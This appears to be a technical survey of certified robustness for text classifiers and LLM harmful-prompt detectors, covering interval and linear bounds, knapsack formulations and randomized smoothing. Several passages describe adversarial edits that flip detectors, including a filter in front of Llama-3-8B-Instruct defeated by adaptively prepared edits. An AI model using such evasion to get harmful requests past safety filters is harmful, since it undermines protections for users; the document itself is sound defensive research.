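# Certified robustness of language models to character and token edits: knapsack bounds and their assumptions

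## What a robustness certificate for text promises

A robustness certificate for a text model is a proof that no edit within a stated budget can change the model's decision on a given input. The model might sort film reviews into positive and negative, or flag harmful requests before they reach a chatbot. The budget is usually the number of characters, words or tokens that an attacker may change. Certificates matter because very small edits do change decisions, and a search for such edits can miss them.

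*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) describes a sentiment classifier that correctly labelled the line "you've seen them a million times" as negative, but labelled it positive when a one-letter typo turned "seen" into "sern". An automated attack had searched the line for damaging typos and failed to flip the label. The researchers found "sern" only by running the classifier on every typo that their rules allowed.

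### What counts as an edit

A character is a single letter, digit, space or punctuation mark, and a word is roughly the text between two spaces. Most language models take tokens as input instead. A tokenizer, a program that runs before the model, splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary and passes the model a number for each one. These are mostly subword tokens. A common word has its own token, while a rare word is split into pieces, some as short as one character. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compares ten tokenizers with vocabularies of 32,000 to 200,000 tokens.

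The number of edits depends on the unit. Mistyping "seen" as "sern" changes one character and one word. But a tokenizer that has a single token for "seen" may need two for "sern", and then the typo counts as two token edits, a substitution and an insertion. So there is no fixed rate for converting a character budget into a token budget.

Hamming distance, which papers also call the ℓ0 distance, is the number of positions at which two texts of equal length differ. It is 1 between "seen" and "sern", and undefined between "seen" and "see" because their lengths differ. Edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the least number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other, so "seen" and "see" are at edit distance 1. The two measures can differ widely even for texts of equal length. Counted in words, "really a good film" and "a good film really" have Hamming distance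 4, since every position has changed, but edit distance 2, since one can be turned into the other by deleting "really" at the front and inserting it at the end.

A budget can also restrict which edits the attacker may use. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) lets the attacker replace any number of words, but each replacement must come from a fixed list of synonyms for the original word. A certificate under this budget doesn't cover a typo such as "sern" for "seen", because "sern" isn't a synonym.

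### Certificate, certified radius, certified accuracy

Let f be the model, x the text and N(x) the set of all texts that the attacker can reach from x within the budget. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) defines a certificate as a guarantee that f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in N(x). When the budget is a number of edits, the certified radius is the largest number for which the guarantee holds. Each radius applies to only one input, so under the same model a blunt review may have a radius of 4 and an ambivalent one a radius of 0. A text has no certificate until someone runs the certification procedure on it.

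That definition doesn't require the decision to be right. A detector that labels every text harmful has an unlimited radius on every input but is useless. Certified accuracy therefore counts only the test inputs that the model both classifies correctly and certifies at a given radius. Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 reviews right, and 60 of those 90 have a certified radius of at least 1. Its certified accuracy is 60% at radius 1 and cannot rise at larger radii. Ye and colleagues reached 87.35% certified accuracy on IMDB film reviews with the language model BERT, allowing every word to be swapped for a synonym. An ordinarily trained BERT scored 91% on the unedited reviews and 20.1% under one synonym attack.

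For a safety detector, the useful guarantee covers harmful prompts, because an attacker wants a harmful request to pass as safe and has little reason to want the opposite. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) therefore certifies only harmful prompts. Ordinary testing has to measure how often the detector flags safe prompts, and a certified figure is hard to judge without that rate.

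### What a failed attack leaves open

The usual way to test a model's robustness is to attack it. A successful attack finds an edit that flips the decision, but if the attack fails, such an edit may still exist. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) makes this point about image classifiers.

Huang and colleagues trained a character-level sentiment classifier on adversarial examples, a common defence, and tested it with up to three typos per sentence. Its accuracy was 74.9% against an automated attack but 25.8% when they tried every allowed typo. The attack therefore missed a successful edit for about half of the test sentences.

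Defences for chatbots show the same pattern. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) placed a filter that screens out improbable-looking text in front of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested the system on 50 harmful prompts. The system refused all 50 when the attacker prepared the edits against the undefended model, but none when the attacker prepared them against the model and filter together.

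Attacks therefore give an upper bound on robustness, and certificates give a lower bound. For example, if an attack flips the decision on a text with three edits, the true radius for that text is at most 2, and if a certificate covers one edit, the radius is at least 1. When the two bounds differ, the attack was too weak or the certificate too cautious, and the bounds alone are not enough to tell which. Most certificates are cautious by design. The procedure either proves that the decision holds or gives no answer, and it may give no answer even when no permitted edit can flip the decision.

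The gap can be wide for defences that add random noise to the input. In tests by Chen and colleagues, a strong attack with 20 added tokens still left more than 60% of responses as refusals against several of these defences. Twenty freely chosen tokens are enough to turn a harmful request into a harmless one, so a detector should be easy to flip, and they conclude that the randomness hampered the attack's search. This seems right to me, and it is the main reason noisy defences need certificates more than others do.

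### Why nobody can simply try every edit

Exhaustive search worked for the typos because each character had only one permitted replacement, a neighbouring key. Even so, the longest search for three typos ran the classifier 1,436,026 times on one sentence. The researchers gave up on exhaustive search at four typos.

The count is far larger when any token in the vocabulary can be a substitute, for example with a text of 20 tokens, a vocabulary of 50,000 and a budget of two substitutions.

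- One substitution: 20 positions, each with 49,999 other tokens, gives 999,980 texts.
- Two substitutions: 190 pairs of positions, each with 49,999² combinations, gives 474,981,000,190 texts.

Including the original, that makes 474,982,000,171 texts, or about 475 billion. At a thousand model runs per second, checking them all would take 15 years for one short input. A vocabulary of 200,000 tokens would multiply the total by 16, and allowing a third substitution would multiply it by about 300,000.

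Even if the attacker can only substitute synonyms, there are too many possible texts to check one by one when every word can be changed. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, counted a median of 10³¹ possible rewrites per IMDB review, and 10²⁷¹ for the review with the most. A certificate has to cover all of these texts without checking each one.

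### Randomized smoothing

One way to do so is to compute bounds from the network's weights. The other main way, randomized smoothing, leaves the network alone and changes how people use it. Instead of running the model once on the text, the defender runs it on many randomly damaged copies and averages the results. In symbols,

g(x) = E[f(z)],

where f is now the base model, with an output between 0 and 1, z is a random noisy copy of the text x, and E denotes the average over the noise. For a detector, an output near 1 means "harmful". If the base model answers only 0 or 1, then g(x) is the share of noisy copies on which it answers 1.

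Three kinds of noise recur in work on text:

- Masking noise replaces each token, with probability β, by a mask symbol. The example line might become "you've ___ them a ___ times". Some papers call this the absorbing kernel.
- Replacement noise swaps each token, with probability β, for a random other one from the vocabulary: "you've seen river a million times". Its other name is the uniform kernel. The same idea works on characters.
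- Deletion noise removes each token with probability ψ and closes the gap: "you've them a times". Because it changes the length of the text, it suits certificates against insertions and deletions.

The clean score, p_A, is the smoothed score on the unedited text. The worst-case score, p_adv, is the lower bound that the certificate can prove for the score after any edit within the budget. If p_adv is at or above a threshold τ, no edit within the budget can change the decision, and the text is certified. With two classes, τ is usually 0.5, but the operator of a detector may set it much lower.

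Averaging over noisy copies of a text limits how much an edit can change the score. Suppose the noise masks each token with probability 0.9, and the attacker substitutes one token. In nine copies out of ten, the mask covers the edited position, and the base model receives the same input as it would from the clean text. Only the remaining tenth can differ, so the score can fall by at most 0.1. A clean score of 0.95 therefore guarantees at least 0.85 after any single substitution. Solving a knapsack problem gives sharper and more general bounds, which rely on the same overlap between the noisy copies of the two texts.

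The argument depends only on the base model's average, so it applies equally to a small classifier and to a large model behind a paid interface. The drawback is the noise, which at that masking rate leaves only two of 20 tokens on average, and few models can score 0.95 on so little text. The guarantee covers only the smoothed model g, so an operator who certifies g but runs f once on the raw text to save computing time has no guarantee.

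### Proofs with and without a confidence level

Computing g(x) exactly is usually infeasible. A 20-token text has 2²⁰ possible noisy copies under masking alone, about a million, and roughly 10⁹⁴ under replacement noise with a 50,000-token vocabulary. The defender instead samples noisy copies and uses a lower confidence bound, a value that the true clean score exceeds with, say, 99% confidence. Chen and colleagues drew a million samples per prompt at 99% confidence.

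The remaining 1% is the chance that an unlucky sample made the clean score look better than it is, not the share of edits that get through. If the bound on the clean score is valid, the certificate covers every edit within the radius, including those of an attacker who knows the whole system. The system carries a similar risk in use, because it also has to estimate the score of each incoming text from samples.

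A deterministic certificate, such as a bound computed from the model's weights, has no such failure probability. *Certified Robustness under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) obtains one for edit distance from a single run of the model. The proof applies to convolutional classifiers, a fairly simple type of network. So the choice is often between a deterministic certificate for a restricted kind of model and one that holds with 99% confidence for nearly any model.

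### A short history

Certificates for text date from 2019, when Jia and colleagues and, independently, the group that ran the typo experiments adapted interval methods from image recognition, mostly to prove robustness against synonym swaps. These methods track the range of values that each layer of a network can take. In the same year, Cohen and colleagues proved a tight guarantee for smoothing images with Gaussian noise, improving on others' looser bounds, and certified 49% accuracy on the large ImageNet collection against small perturbations. Ye and colleagues brought smoothing to text in 2020 with random synonym swaps, and *RS-Del* extended it to insertions and deletions in 2023, with malware detection as its test case. Also in 2023, Kumar and colleagues built a certified safety detector on the language model Llama 2 that erases tokens from a prompt and checks what remains. It certifiably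 caught 92% of harmful prompts. Later, Chen and colleagues certified a smoothed GPT-4o detector to an average radius of 2.02 token substitutions, and *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) let the deletion rate vary with the length of the text. Work on word substitution also continues. *CluCERT* (2025) smooths language models with semantically similar words, and *S-GBT* (2026) returns to synonym swaps.

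## Certifying a model from its weights: packing edits into a budget

The interval methods of 2019 use interval bound propagation, which redoes the network's arithmetic with ranges in place of single numbers. A language model turns each word or token into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and then only adds, multiplies and applies a few simple functions. Anyone who has the weights can therefore start with a range for every number in the input and use fixed rules to compute a range for every number in the first layer, then the second, and so on up to the output.

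The margin is the score of the class the model chose minus the highest score among the other classes. The decision stays the same as long as the margin is above 0, so a positive lower bound on the margin that holds for every permitted edit is a certificate.

### A box, a linear layer and a ReLU

Take a one-word review, "good", with "fine" and "nice" as the permitted substitutes, and suppose that embeddings have only two coordinates, x and y:

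- good: (0.6, 0.2)
- fine: (0.4, 0.3)
- nice: (0.7, 0.5)

Jia and colleagues first draw a box around these points, using the smallest and largest value of each coordinate over all the permitted words. Here x runs from 0.4 to 0.7 and y from 0.2 to 0.5. A longer text has one such box per word.

Next comes a linear layer, in which every output is a weighted sum of the inputs. To find the lowest possible output, use the lower end of an input's range where its weight is positive and the upper end where its weight is negative. The highest output needs the opposite choice. With l and u for the lower and upper ends, W⁺ and W⁻ for the positive and negative parts of the weights, and b for the constant term, the rule is

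lower = W⁺l + W⁻u + b, upper = W⁺u + W⁻l + b.

Suppose the layer computes 2x − y and y − x. Then 2x − y lies between 2 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3 and 2 × 0.7 − 0.2 = 1.2, and y − x lies between −0.5 and 0.1.

ReLU turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. Since its output never falls when its input rises, we can bound the output by applying ReLU to both ends of each range. This gives 0.3 to 1.2 for the first number and 0 to 0.1 for the second. In this example, the margin is the first number minus four times the second, so its lower bound is 0.3 − 4 × 0.1 = −0.1. Because this bound is negative, there is no certificate.

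Yet no permitted word comes close to changing this toy model's prediction. The actual margins are 1.0 for "good", 0.5 for "fine" and 0.9 for "nice". The bound of −0.1 comes from the corner of the box at (0.4, 0.5), which combines the x of "fine" with the y of "nice" and does not correspond to any permitted word.

This slack accumulates across layers. Jia and colleagues also worked out interval rules for multiplication and for softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights. Each rule treats its inputs as if they could vary independently, so every layer adds combinations that no text can produce. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no usable interval result for BERT, because the intervals grow exponentially with the number of layers.

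In 2019, both groups reduced the slack by adding the worst-case loss that the intervals allow to the ordinary training loss, so the network learned weights that keep the intervals narrow. On IMDB, Jia and colleagues reached 75% accuracy under an attack that swaps words for similar ones, compared with 8% for an ordinarily trained model and 35% for one trained on extra, altered copies of the reviews. Huang and colleagues, who ran the typo experiments, trained a character-level model that kept 73.1% accuracy when they tried every permitted combination of three typos, compared with 25.8% after adversarial training. Accuracy on unedited sentences fell from 79.8% to 74.2%.

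The choice of embeddings also matters, because a box fits some clusters of points better than others. Huang and colleagues could certify up to 33.2% more examples when they switched to embeddings that place synonyms close together.

### When any character may replace any other

The box works for synonyms because each word has a short list. If the attacker can instead change any k characters to any other characters, every position might be among the k, so the box at every position has to enclose the embeddings of the whole alphabet. Together these boxes contain every text of the same length, as Abad Rocamora and colleagues point out. For example, "charming" and "terrible" both have eight letters, so the same boxes contain both. No useful classifier gives all of those texts the same label, so certification with these boxes is impossible. The boxes are also the same for one edit as for eight,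 so the calculation no longer depends on the budget.

Huang and colleagues ran into this problem in 2019 with keyboard typos, where the box around all texts with a few typos also contained texts with a typo in every position. They replaced the box with a tighter shape, a simplex. To cover k edits, they took every text one edit away from the original, treated each edit as an arrow from the original's embedding to the new one, and stretched each arrow to k times its length. The simplex is the region spanned by the original's embedding and the tips of the stretched arrows. It contains every text with k edits at different positions, because the combined effect of k edits is the sum of their arrows, which equals the average of the k stretched arrows.

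To compute intervals from the simplex, they ran each vertex through the first layer and took the lowest and highest values, then continued with ordinary interval rules. This was practical for keyboard typos because a sentence in their sentiment data had at most 206 one-typo versions. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues allowed any character to be inserted, deleted or replaced, the maximum was 33,742 for sentiment sentences and 85,686 for news items. They found training on the intervals impractical at that size.

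The simplex also overestimates what an attacker can do, because stretching an edit's arrow to k times its length amounts to making the same edit k times. If the two most harmful edits lower a linear model's margin by 0.8 and 0.5, together they lower it by 1.3, but the simplex allows for 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. A tighter bound has to add the effects of different edits.

### The knapsack over edits

Adding up edits requires a lower bound on the margin that is linear in the embeddings. Linear bound propagation builds one by replacing each curved or kinked function in the network with a straight line on the safe side of it. In the toy model, the input to the second ReLU, y − x, lies between −0.5 and 0.1. Over that range the ReLU never rises above the line (y − x + 0.5)/6. The margin subtracts four times the ReLU, so putting the line in its place can only lower the result:

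margin ≥ (8/3)x − (5/3)y − 1/3.

The right-hand side is 0.93 for "good", 0.23 for "fine" and 0.70 for "nice". All three are positive, so the linear bound certifies the review that the intervals could not. It does better because it keeps track of x and y through the whole calculation and its last step evaluates real words instead of corners of a box.

The same numbers give a price for each edit. Replacing "good" by "fine" lowers the bound by 0.70, and replacing it by "nice" lowers it by 0.23. Call this drop the loss of the edit. In a longer text, a linear bound is a sum with one term per position, so the losses of edits at different positions simply add up. If m is the value of the bound on the unedited text, then for any edited text x′

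margin(x′) ≥ m − (total loss of the edits made).

The worst case is the set of edits with the greatest total loss that fits in the budget, with at most one substitute per position. This is a knapsack problem in which the edits are the items, their losses the values and their costs the weights. (Smoothing leads to a different knapsack, whose items are noisy copies of the text.)

When every edit uses the same amount of the budget, sorting is enough to solve the problem. The solution is the sum of the k largest losses, counting only the most harmful substitute at each position and leaving out negative losses. If m exceeds this sum, the text is certified for k edits.

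Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, wrote software that derives linear bounds for almost any network, and applied it to texts in which an attacker may swap up to δ words for synonyms. They found the worst case by dynamic programming, a technique that builds the answer to a large problem from a table of answers to smaller ones. Let g(i, j) be the lowest value of the linear bound over the first i words when j of them have changed. Word i either stays or changes, so g(i, j) is the smaller of two numbers:

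- g(i − 1, j) plus the term for the original word
- g(i − 1, j − 1) plus the lowest term among its synonyms

The bound for the whole text is the lowest entry in the last row, for j from 0 to δ. A 200-word review has about 82 billion possible sets of six words to change, but the table has only about 1,400 entries. Since each substitution uses one unit of the budget here, sorting the losses would give the same answer.

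Xu and colleagues tested small sentiment classifiers on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences. Their transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, had the following certified accuracy, in per cent.

| Training | Bound | Unedited | 1 swap | 2 swaps | 3 swaps | 6 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Intervals | 82.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Ordinary | Linear | 82.0 | 65.0 | 51.2 | 44.5 | 38.7 |
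| For 6 swaps | Intervals | 78.4 | 76.6 | 76.6 | 76.6 | 76.6 |
| For 6 swaps | Linear, with intervals inside | 78.5 | 77.4 | 77.4 | 77.4 | 77.4 |

The interval figures don't change with the number of swaps, as expected, because the box allows every swap at once. Linear bounds make the largest difference for the ordinarily trained transformer, where intervals certify almost nothing. But they certified 0% for an ordinarily trained LSTM, an older network that reads text word by word. After training for robustness, the two kinds of bound differ by less than one percentage point, and accuracy on unedited sentences is about 3.5 points lower than with ordinary training.

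### Unequal costs and unsafe shortcuts

Word substitutions use different amounts of the budget when the budget counts characters but the model takes words as input. Changing "good" to "food" takes one character edit, while changing it to "fine" takes four. Choosing the edits is then a 0-1 knapsack problem, in which the attacker makes each edit completely or not at all, and adding up the largest losses no longer works.

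Suppose a text offers three possible edits, at different positions, to an attacker with a budget of 4 characters:

- A: loss 0.8, cost 3
- B: loss 0.5, cost 2
- C: loss 0.45, cost 2

Dynamic programming still gives the exact answer if the table has a column for each budget amount. Each entry below is the greatest loss achievable with the edits considered so far.

| Edits considered | Budget 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
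|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| A, B | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.95 |

The last entry is the larger of two totals. Leaving out C gives 0.8, the entry above. Including C adds 0.45 and leaves a budget of 2, for which the row above gives 0.5, so the total is 0.95. The best attack therefore uses B and C and leaves out A, even though A is the most harmful single edit.

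One shortcut is to let the attacker split edits, which makes the knapsack fractional. The attacker then does best by taking the edits with the highest loss per character first. That means all of A, which uses 3 characters, and half of B with the remaining one, for a total of 0.8 + 0.25 = 1.05. A real attacker can't make half an edit, but the fractional problem includes every real attack, so 1.05 is still a valid upper bound.

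The other shortcut, the greedy method, also takes edits in order of loss per character, but only whole ones. It takes A and stops at 0.8, because neither B nor C fits in the one character left.

Now let the bound on the unedited text be 0.9.

| Method | Loss | What remains of 0.9 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.95 | −0.05 | No certificate |
| Fractional | 1.05 | −0.15 | No certificate |
| Greedy, whole edits | 0.8 | 0.10 | False certificate |

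The greedy calculation wrongly certifies the text. If the model is linear, the losses are exact, and an attacker can flip the decision by making edits B and C. The fractional calculation can fail to certify a robust text, which is a harmless error. With a starting value of 1.0, it would still not certify the text, although the exact calculation leaves 0.05 and proves the text robust.

A relaxation must therefore never underestimate the harm an attacker can do. A greedy search can't provide this guarantee, because a stronger attack may exist even when the search fails to find one. The inputs to the knapsack must not underestimate the harm either, so each straight line must bound the function it replaces on the side that favours the attacker, and rounding must never reduce a loss. The list of edits must also be complete. If every edit uses the same amount of the budget, only the most harmful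 substitute at each position matters. Otherwise, the calculation has to consider all substitutes, because a less harmful one that uses less of the budget can be part of the strongest attack.

For most texts, there's no reason to use a shortcut. A 200-word review with a budget of 10 characters needs a table of about 2,200 entries, which a computer fills almost instantly.

### LipsLev and edit distance

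All of these bounds compare two texts position by position, which doesn't work for insertions and deletions. If an attacker deletes the first letter of a review, every later letter moves one place to the left, so a single edit looks like a change to nearly every position. LipsLev, the method of Abad Rocamora and colleagues, instead uses one number, G, for all edits. G, called a Lipschitz constant, is the most that inserting, deleting or substituting one character anywhere in any text can change the margin. Therefore, k edits change the margin by at most kG.

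To find G, they compute a constant for each layer, which requires a way to measure distance between the sequences of vectors that represent texts inside the network. They use the ERP distance (edit distance with real penalty), which works like ordinary edit distance except that the amount each edit adds to the distance depends on the vectors. Inserting or deleting a vector adds its length, and replacing vector a with vector b adds the length of a − b. For example, treat each number in (2, 5, 1) and (5, 1) as a one-dimensional vector. These sequences can't be compared position by position because they have different lengths, but their ERP distance is 2, the amount added by deleting the 2.

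The classifiers in question are convolutional. They slide a window of q positions along the text, apply the same weights at each stop and add up the results. Each stage has its own constant:

- Embedding: the length of the longest character vector or the largest distance between two of them, whichever is greater. The first covers insertions and deletions, the second substitutions.
- Convolution: the sum of the norms of its q weight matrices, one for each position in the window. (The norm is the most by which a matrix can stretch a vector.) An input vector passes through all q matrices as the window slides over it.
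- ReLU: 1, since it never moves two inputs further apart.
- Output: the length of the difference between the weight vectors of the two classes.

G is the product of these constants. It is a valid upper bound because the constant of a chain of functions is never larger than the product of their constants, as Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) prove in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. The bound may be much larger than necessary, since a layer may never produce the change that the next layer amplifies most.

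The certified radius is then the margin divided by G, rounded up, minus one. With constants of 0.5 for the embedding, 3 for the convolution and 0.8 for the output, G is 1.2. A text with a margin of 2.7 has a ratio of 2.25 and a certified radius of 2. If the margin is 2.4, the ratio is exactly 2, but the certified radius is 1, because two edits might reduce the margin to 0 and the certificate requires it to stay above 0. With more than two classes, the certified radius is the smallest of those calculated for each rival class.

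In knapsack terms, LipsLev assumes that every edit uses one unit of the budget and causes the same loss, G, which is at least as large as the loss from the worst edit anywhere. This assumption lets it certify with one run of the model, but also makes the bound loose.

Ordinary training makes G far too large. On SST-2, Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured values from 129 to 2,850, depending on the norm, and could certify nothing. They therefore divided each layer's output by its constant during training, which keeps G at or below 1. With the norm that had given 129, this lowered accuracy on unedited sentences from 87.2% to 66.6%. Always guessing the more common class scores 55.7%.

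The main result is for AG-News, a collection of news items to sort by topic. The best model classified 74.80% of unedited items correctly. LipsLev certified 38.80% of items at distance 1 and 13.93% at distance 2. Checking every possible edit at distance 1 gave a true figure of 62.07%, so LipsLev certified a little under two thirds of the items that were actually robust. The interval method certified 29.10% at the same distance. An exhaustive check at distance 2 took too long, but an attack left 46.47% of items correctly classified, so the true figure is between 13.93% and 46.47%.

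LipsLev took about 0.01 seconds per item, compared with 29 seconds for the exhaustive check and 32 for intervals. In the paper's timings, it was roughly 900 to 140,000 times faster than exhaustive checking, depending on the dataset and norm. That is about three to five orders of magnitude, although the paper describes the method as four to seven orders faster than both alternatives.

Results elsewhere depended strongly on text length. The best certified accuracy at distance 2 was 75.33% on long news articles, in a test of 50 articles, and 1.83% on the short sentences of SST-2. One character matters less in a long text, and on AG-News the items that LipsLev certified averaged 259 characters, compared with 228 for those it didn't.

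### Extensions to transformers

LipsLev covers only convolutional classifiers, and the models in its tests had a single convolutional layer. Abad Rocamora and colleagues name three main obstacles to extending it to transformers. First, the tokenizer that converts characters into the model's input has no known Lipschitz constant. Second, transformers that read characters directly, without a tokenizer, classify text poorly. Third, self-attention, which relates tokens to one another, has no finite Lipschitz constant. It multiplies its inputs together, so the effect of a small change grows without limit as the inputs grow.

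Later work has mostly stayed with substitutions. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) bounds how far a model's output can vary with its input and trains the model to make that bound small. *S-GBT* extends the approach to how far the model's gradients can vary.

In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) improve the linear bounds for the products inside self-attention. If x and y both lie between 0 and 1, then x and y are each a valid linear upper bound on xy, and earlier software always used the same one. Any weighted average of the two is also valid, so they let an optimiser choose the weights separately for each product until the lower bound on the margin turns positive. A poor choice of weights only makes the bound looser.

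They tested ten models, including transformers of up to six layers and TinyBERT, a compact version of BERT. With six layers, the largest perturbation they could certify was up to 3.6 times as large as before. But the perturbation is a small shift in one word's embedding, so the certificate covers a substitute word only if its embedding lies within that distance, and it doesn't cover insertions. They say transformer verification is still at a very early stage.

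The most surprising result concerns a single attention head, one of the units that make up self-attention. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, shows that the exact worst case for a head is easy to compute when each token has a list of permitted substitutes. A head's output is a weighted average. Each token j contributes a value h_j with a weight proportional to e^(s_j), where the score s_j depends on that token and on the query, the token from whose position the head is reading. Fix the query for the moment. The output exceeds some number λ exactly when

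Σ e^(s_j) (h_j − λ) > 0.

Each term involves only one token, so we can find the worst substitute for each token separately. A search over λ then finds the highest possible output. Repeating this for each candidate query gives the exact answer. With 20 tokens and 10 candidates for each, this requires computing only about 1,900 scores, even though there are 10²⁰ possible texts.

Ataei's attacker may change every token at once. The same step could also handle a budget of k substitutions. This is again the equal-cost knapsack, because for a given λ the worst choice is to change the k tokens that raise the sum most, or k − 1 if the query itself has changed.

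Ataei proves that the problem is NP-hard with as few as two tokens if the tokens range over boxes instead of lists and the query varies too, so no efficient exact method exists unless P = NP. For a single head, replacing a list of substitutes with a box around it, as interval methods do, therefore makes an easy problem hard.

A whole model is harder to certify than a single head. GPT-2 small, the model in Ataei's experiments, has 144 heads in 12 layers, and the worst text for one head may not be the worst for another. From the second layer on, the heads also take as input vectors that earlier layers have already mixed, and the possible values of these vectors can't be reduced to a short list.

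## How smoothing turns certification into a knapsack problem

Randomized smoothing avoids these difficulties because it needs only the base model's clean score. Let x be the original text, x′ the attacked text, and p(z|x) the probability that the noise turns x into the noisy copy z. The smoothed scores before and after the attack are

g(x) = Σ f(z) p(z|x)

g(x′) = Σ f(z) p(z|x′),

where each sum runs over all possible noisy copies. The outputs f(z) are the same in both sums, so the attack changes only the probabilities. The defender chose the noise and can calculate those probabilities exactly. Most of the outputs remain unknown, though, and the defender has only an estimate of their average, p_A.

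### Replacing the model with the worst one possible

The solution is to assume the worst about the unknown outputs. Let h be any function that gives each noisy copy a number between 0 and 1 and has the same clean score as the real model:

Σ h(z) p(z|x) = p_A.

The real model f is one of these functions, so its attacked score can't be lower than the lowest attacked score, Σ h(z) p(z|x′), that any of them can have. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) used this argument to certify models on discrete data, which includes text.

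For example, suppose a detector of harmful prompts has a clean score of 0.7, and the noise can produce only three copies.

| Noisy copy | Probability under the clean text | Probability under the attacked text | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3 |

The detector might output 1 on copies 1 and 3 and 0 on copy 2. The clean score is then 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 and the attacked score is 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7, so the attack doesn't change the score. But the detector might also output 1 on copy 1, 2/3 on copy 2 and 0 on copy 3. The clean score is again 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, but the attacked score is only 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. A defender who knows only the clean score can't rule out this second detector, and so can't guarantee an attacked score above 0.3.

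Chen and colleagues describe the search for the worst function as a fractional knapsack problem. Each noisy copy z is an item. Its weight is its probability under the clean text, its value is its probability under the attacked text, and h(z) is the fraction of it that goes into the knapsack. The total weight must be exactly p_A, and the total value should be as small as possible. Textbook knapsack problems maximize the total value instead, but changing the sign of every value turns one problem into the other.

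In this knapsack problem, the attack is fixed and the model is unknown, whereas in the knapsack over edits, an attacker packs the most harmful edits into a budget. The worst-case model reaches the required clean score by answering correctly on the copies that add least to the score after the attack. A higher clean score fills more of the knapsack with correct answers, so the guarantee is stronger.

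### The greedy rule and its proof

To solve the problem, sort the copies by likelihood ratio, which is value divided by weight, and pack them from the lowest ratio upwards. When the next copy would take the total weight above p_A, pack only the fraction that fits and stop. In the example, copy 1 goes in whole and uses 0.5 of the weight. The remaining 0.2 is two thirds of copy 2. The total value is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, so no detector with a clean score of 0.7 can fall below 0.3. (Chen and colleagues call the likelihood ratio the trading rate, since it gives the attacked score that each unit of clean score brings with it.)

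An exchange argument proves that the rule is optimal. Suppose a function h breaks it, which means that some copy z isn't fully packed while a copy z′ with a higher ratio is at least partly packed. Take a small amount of weight ε out of z′ and put the same amount into z. The clean score stays the same, and the attacked score changes by

ε × (ratio of z − ratio of z′),

which is negative. So h was not the worst function. Any function that packs the copies out of order can be made worse in this way, and only the greedy packing is left. Copies with equal ratios can go in any order, because an exchange between them changes nothing.

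For the detector that outputs 1 on copies 1 and 3, moving its 0.2 of weight from copy 3 to copy 2 lowers the attacked score by 0.2 × (3 − 1) = 0.4, from 0.7 to 0.3.

A copy that the attacked text can't produce has a ratio of 0 and goes in first, because it adds to the clean score but not to the attacked score. A copy that the clean text can't produce has no weight, so the worst function outputs 0 on it.

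A short formula lets a reader check a published bound without repeating the sorting. For any number t of at least 0,

attacked score ≥ t × p_A − Σ max(0, t × weight − value).

The bound holds because a copy with output h contributes h × value to the attacked score, and h × (t × weight − value) is at most max(0, t × weight − value) when h is between 0 and 1. Setting t to the ratio of the copy that the greedy rule splits gives the exact answer. In the example, t is 1, only copy 1 contributes to the sum, and the bound is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. Any other t gives a weaker but still valid bound, such as 0.35 − 0.15 = 0.2 for t = 0.5.

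In practice the defender has only a lower confidence bound on p_A. Chen and colleagues prove that using it is safe, because underestimating the clean score can make the defender miss a valid certificate but can't produce a false one. Suppose the true clean score is 0.7, for which the minimum attacked score is 0.3, but the confidence bound is 0.6. Multiplying every output of the worst function by 6/7 gives a function with a clean score of 0.6 and an attacked score of about 0.26. The minimum for a clean score of 0.6 is therefore at most 0.26, and the greedy rule gives 0.2.

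### Merging copies with the same ratio

Under replacement noise, even a short text has too many noisy copies to sort one by one, but many of them share the same likelihood ratio. Within a group of copies that share a ratio, replacing the outputs of h with their weighted average changes neither the clean score nor the attacked score. The solver can therefore treat each group as one item and needs only the group's total probability under the clean text and under the attacked text.

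Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, write the grouped problem as a linear program, which means minimising a weighted sum under linear constraints. With r_i and r̃_i for the probabilities of group i under the clean and the attacked input, the program is

minimise Σ h_i r̃_i, subject to Σ h_i r_i = p_A and 0 ≤ h_i ≤ 1.

The greedy rule solves it exactly. They and Lee and colleagues both use the inverted ratio, clean probability over attacked probability, and sort from highest to lowest, which gives the same order.

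The number of groups determines how long the calculation takes. Lee and colleagues group the copies by how many positions differ from the clean input and how many differ from the attacked one, which gives up to (n + 1)² groups for an input with n positions. For ImageNet photographs, with about 150,000 positions each, the calculation took around four days for each combination of noise level and radius.

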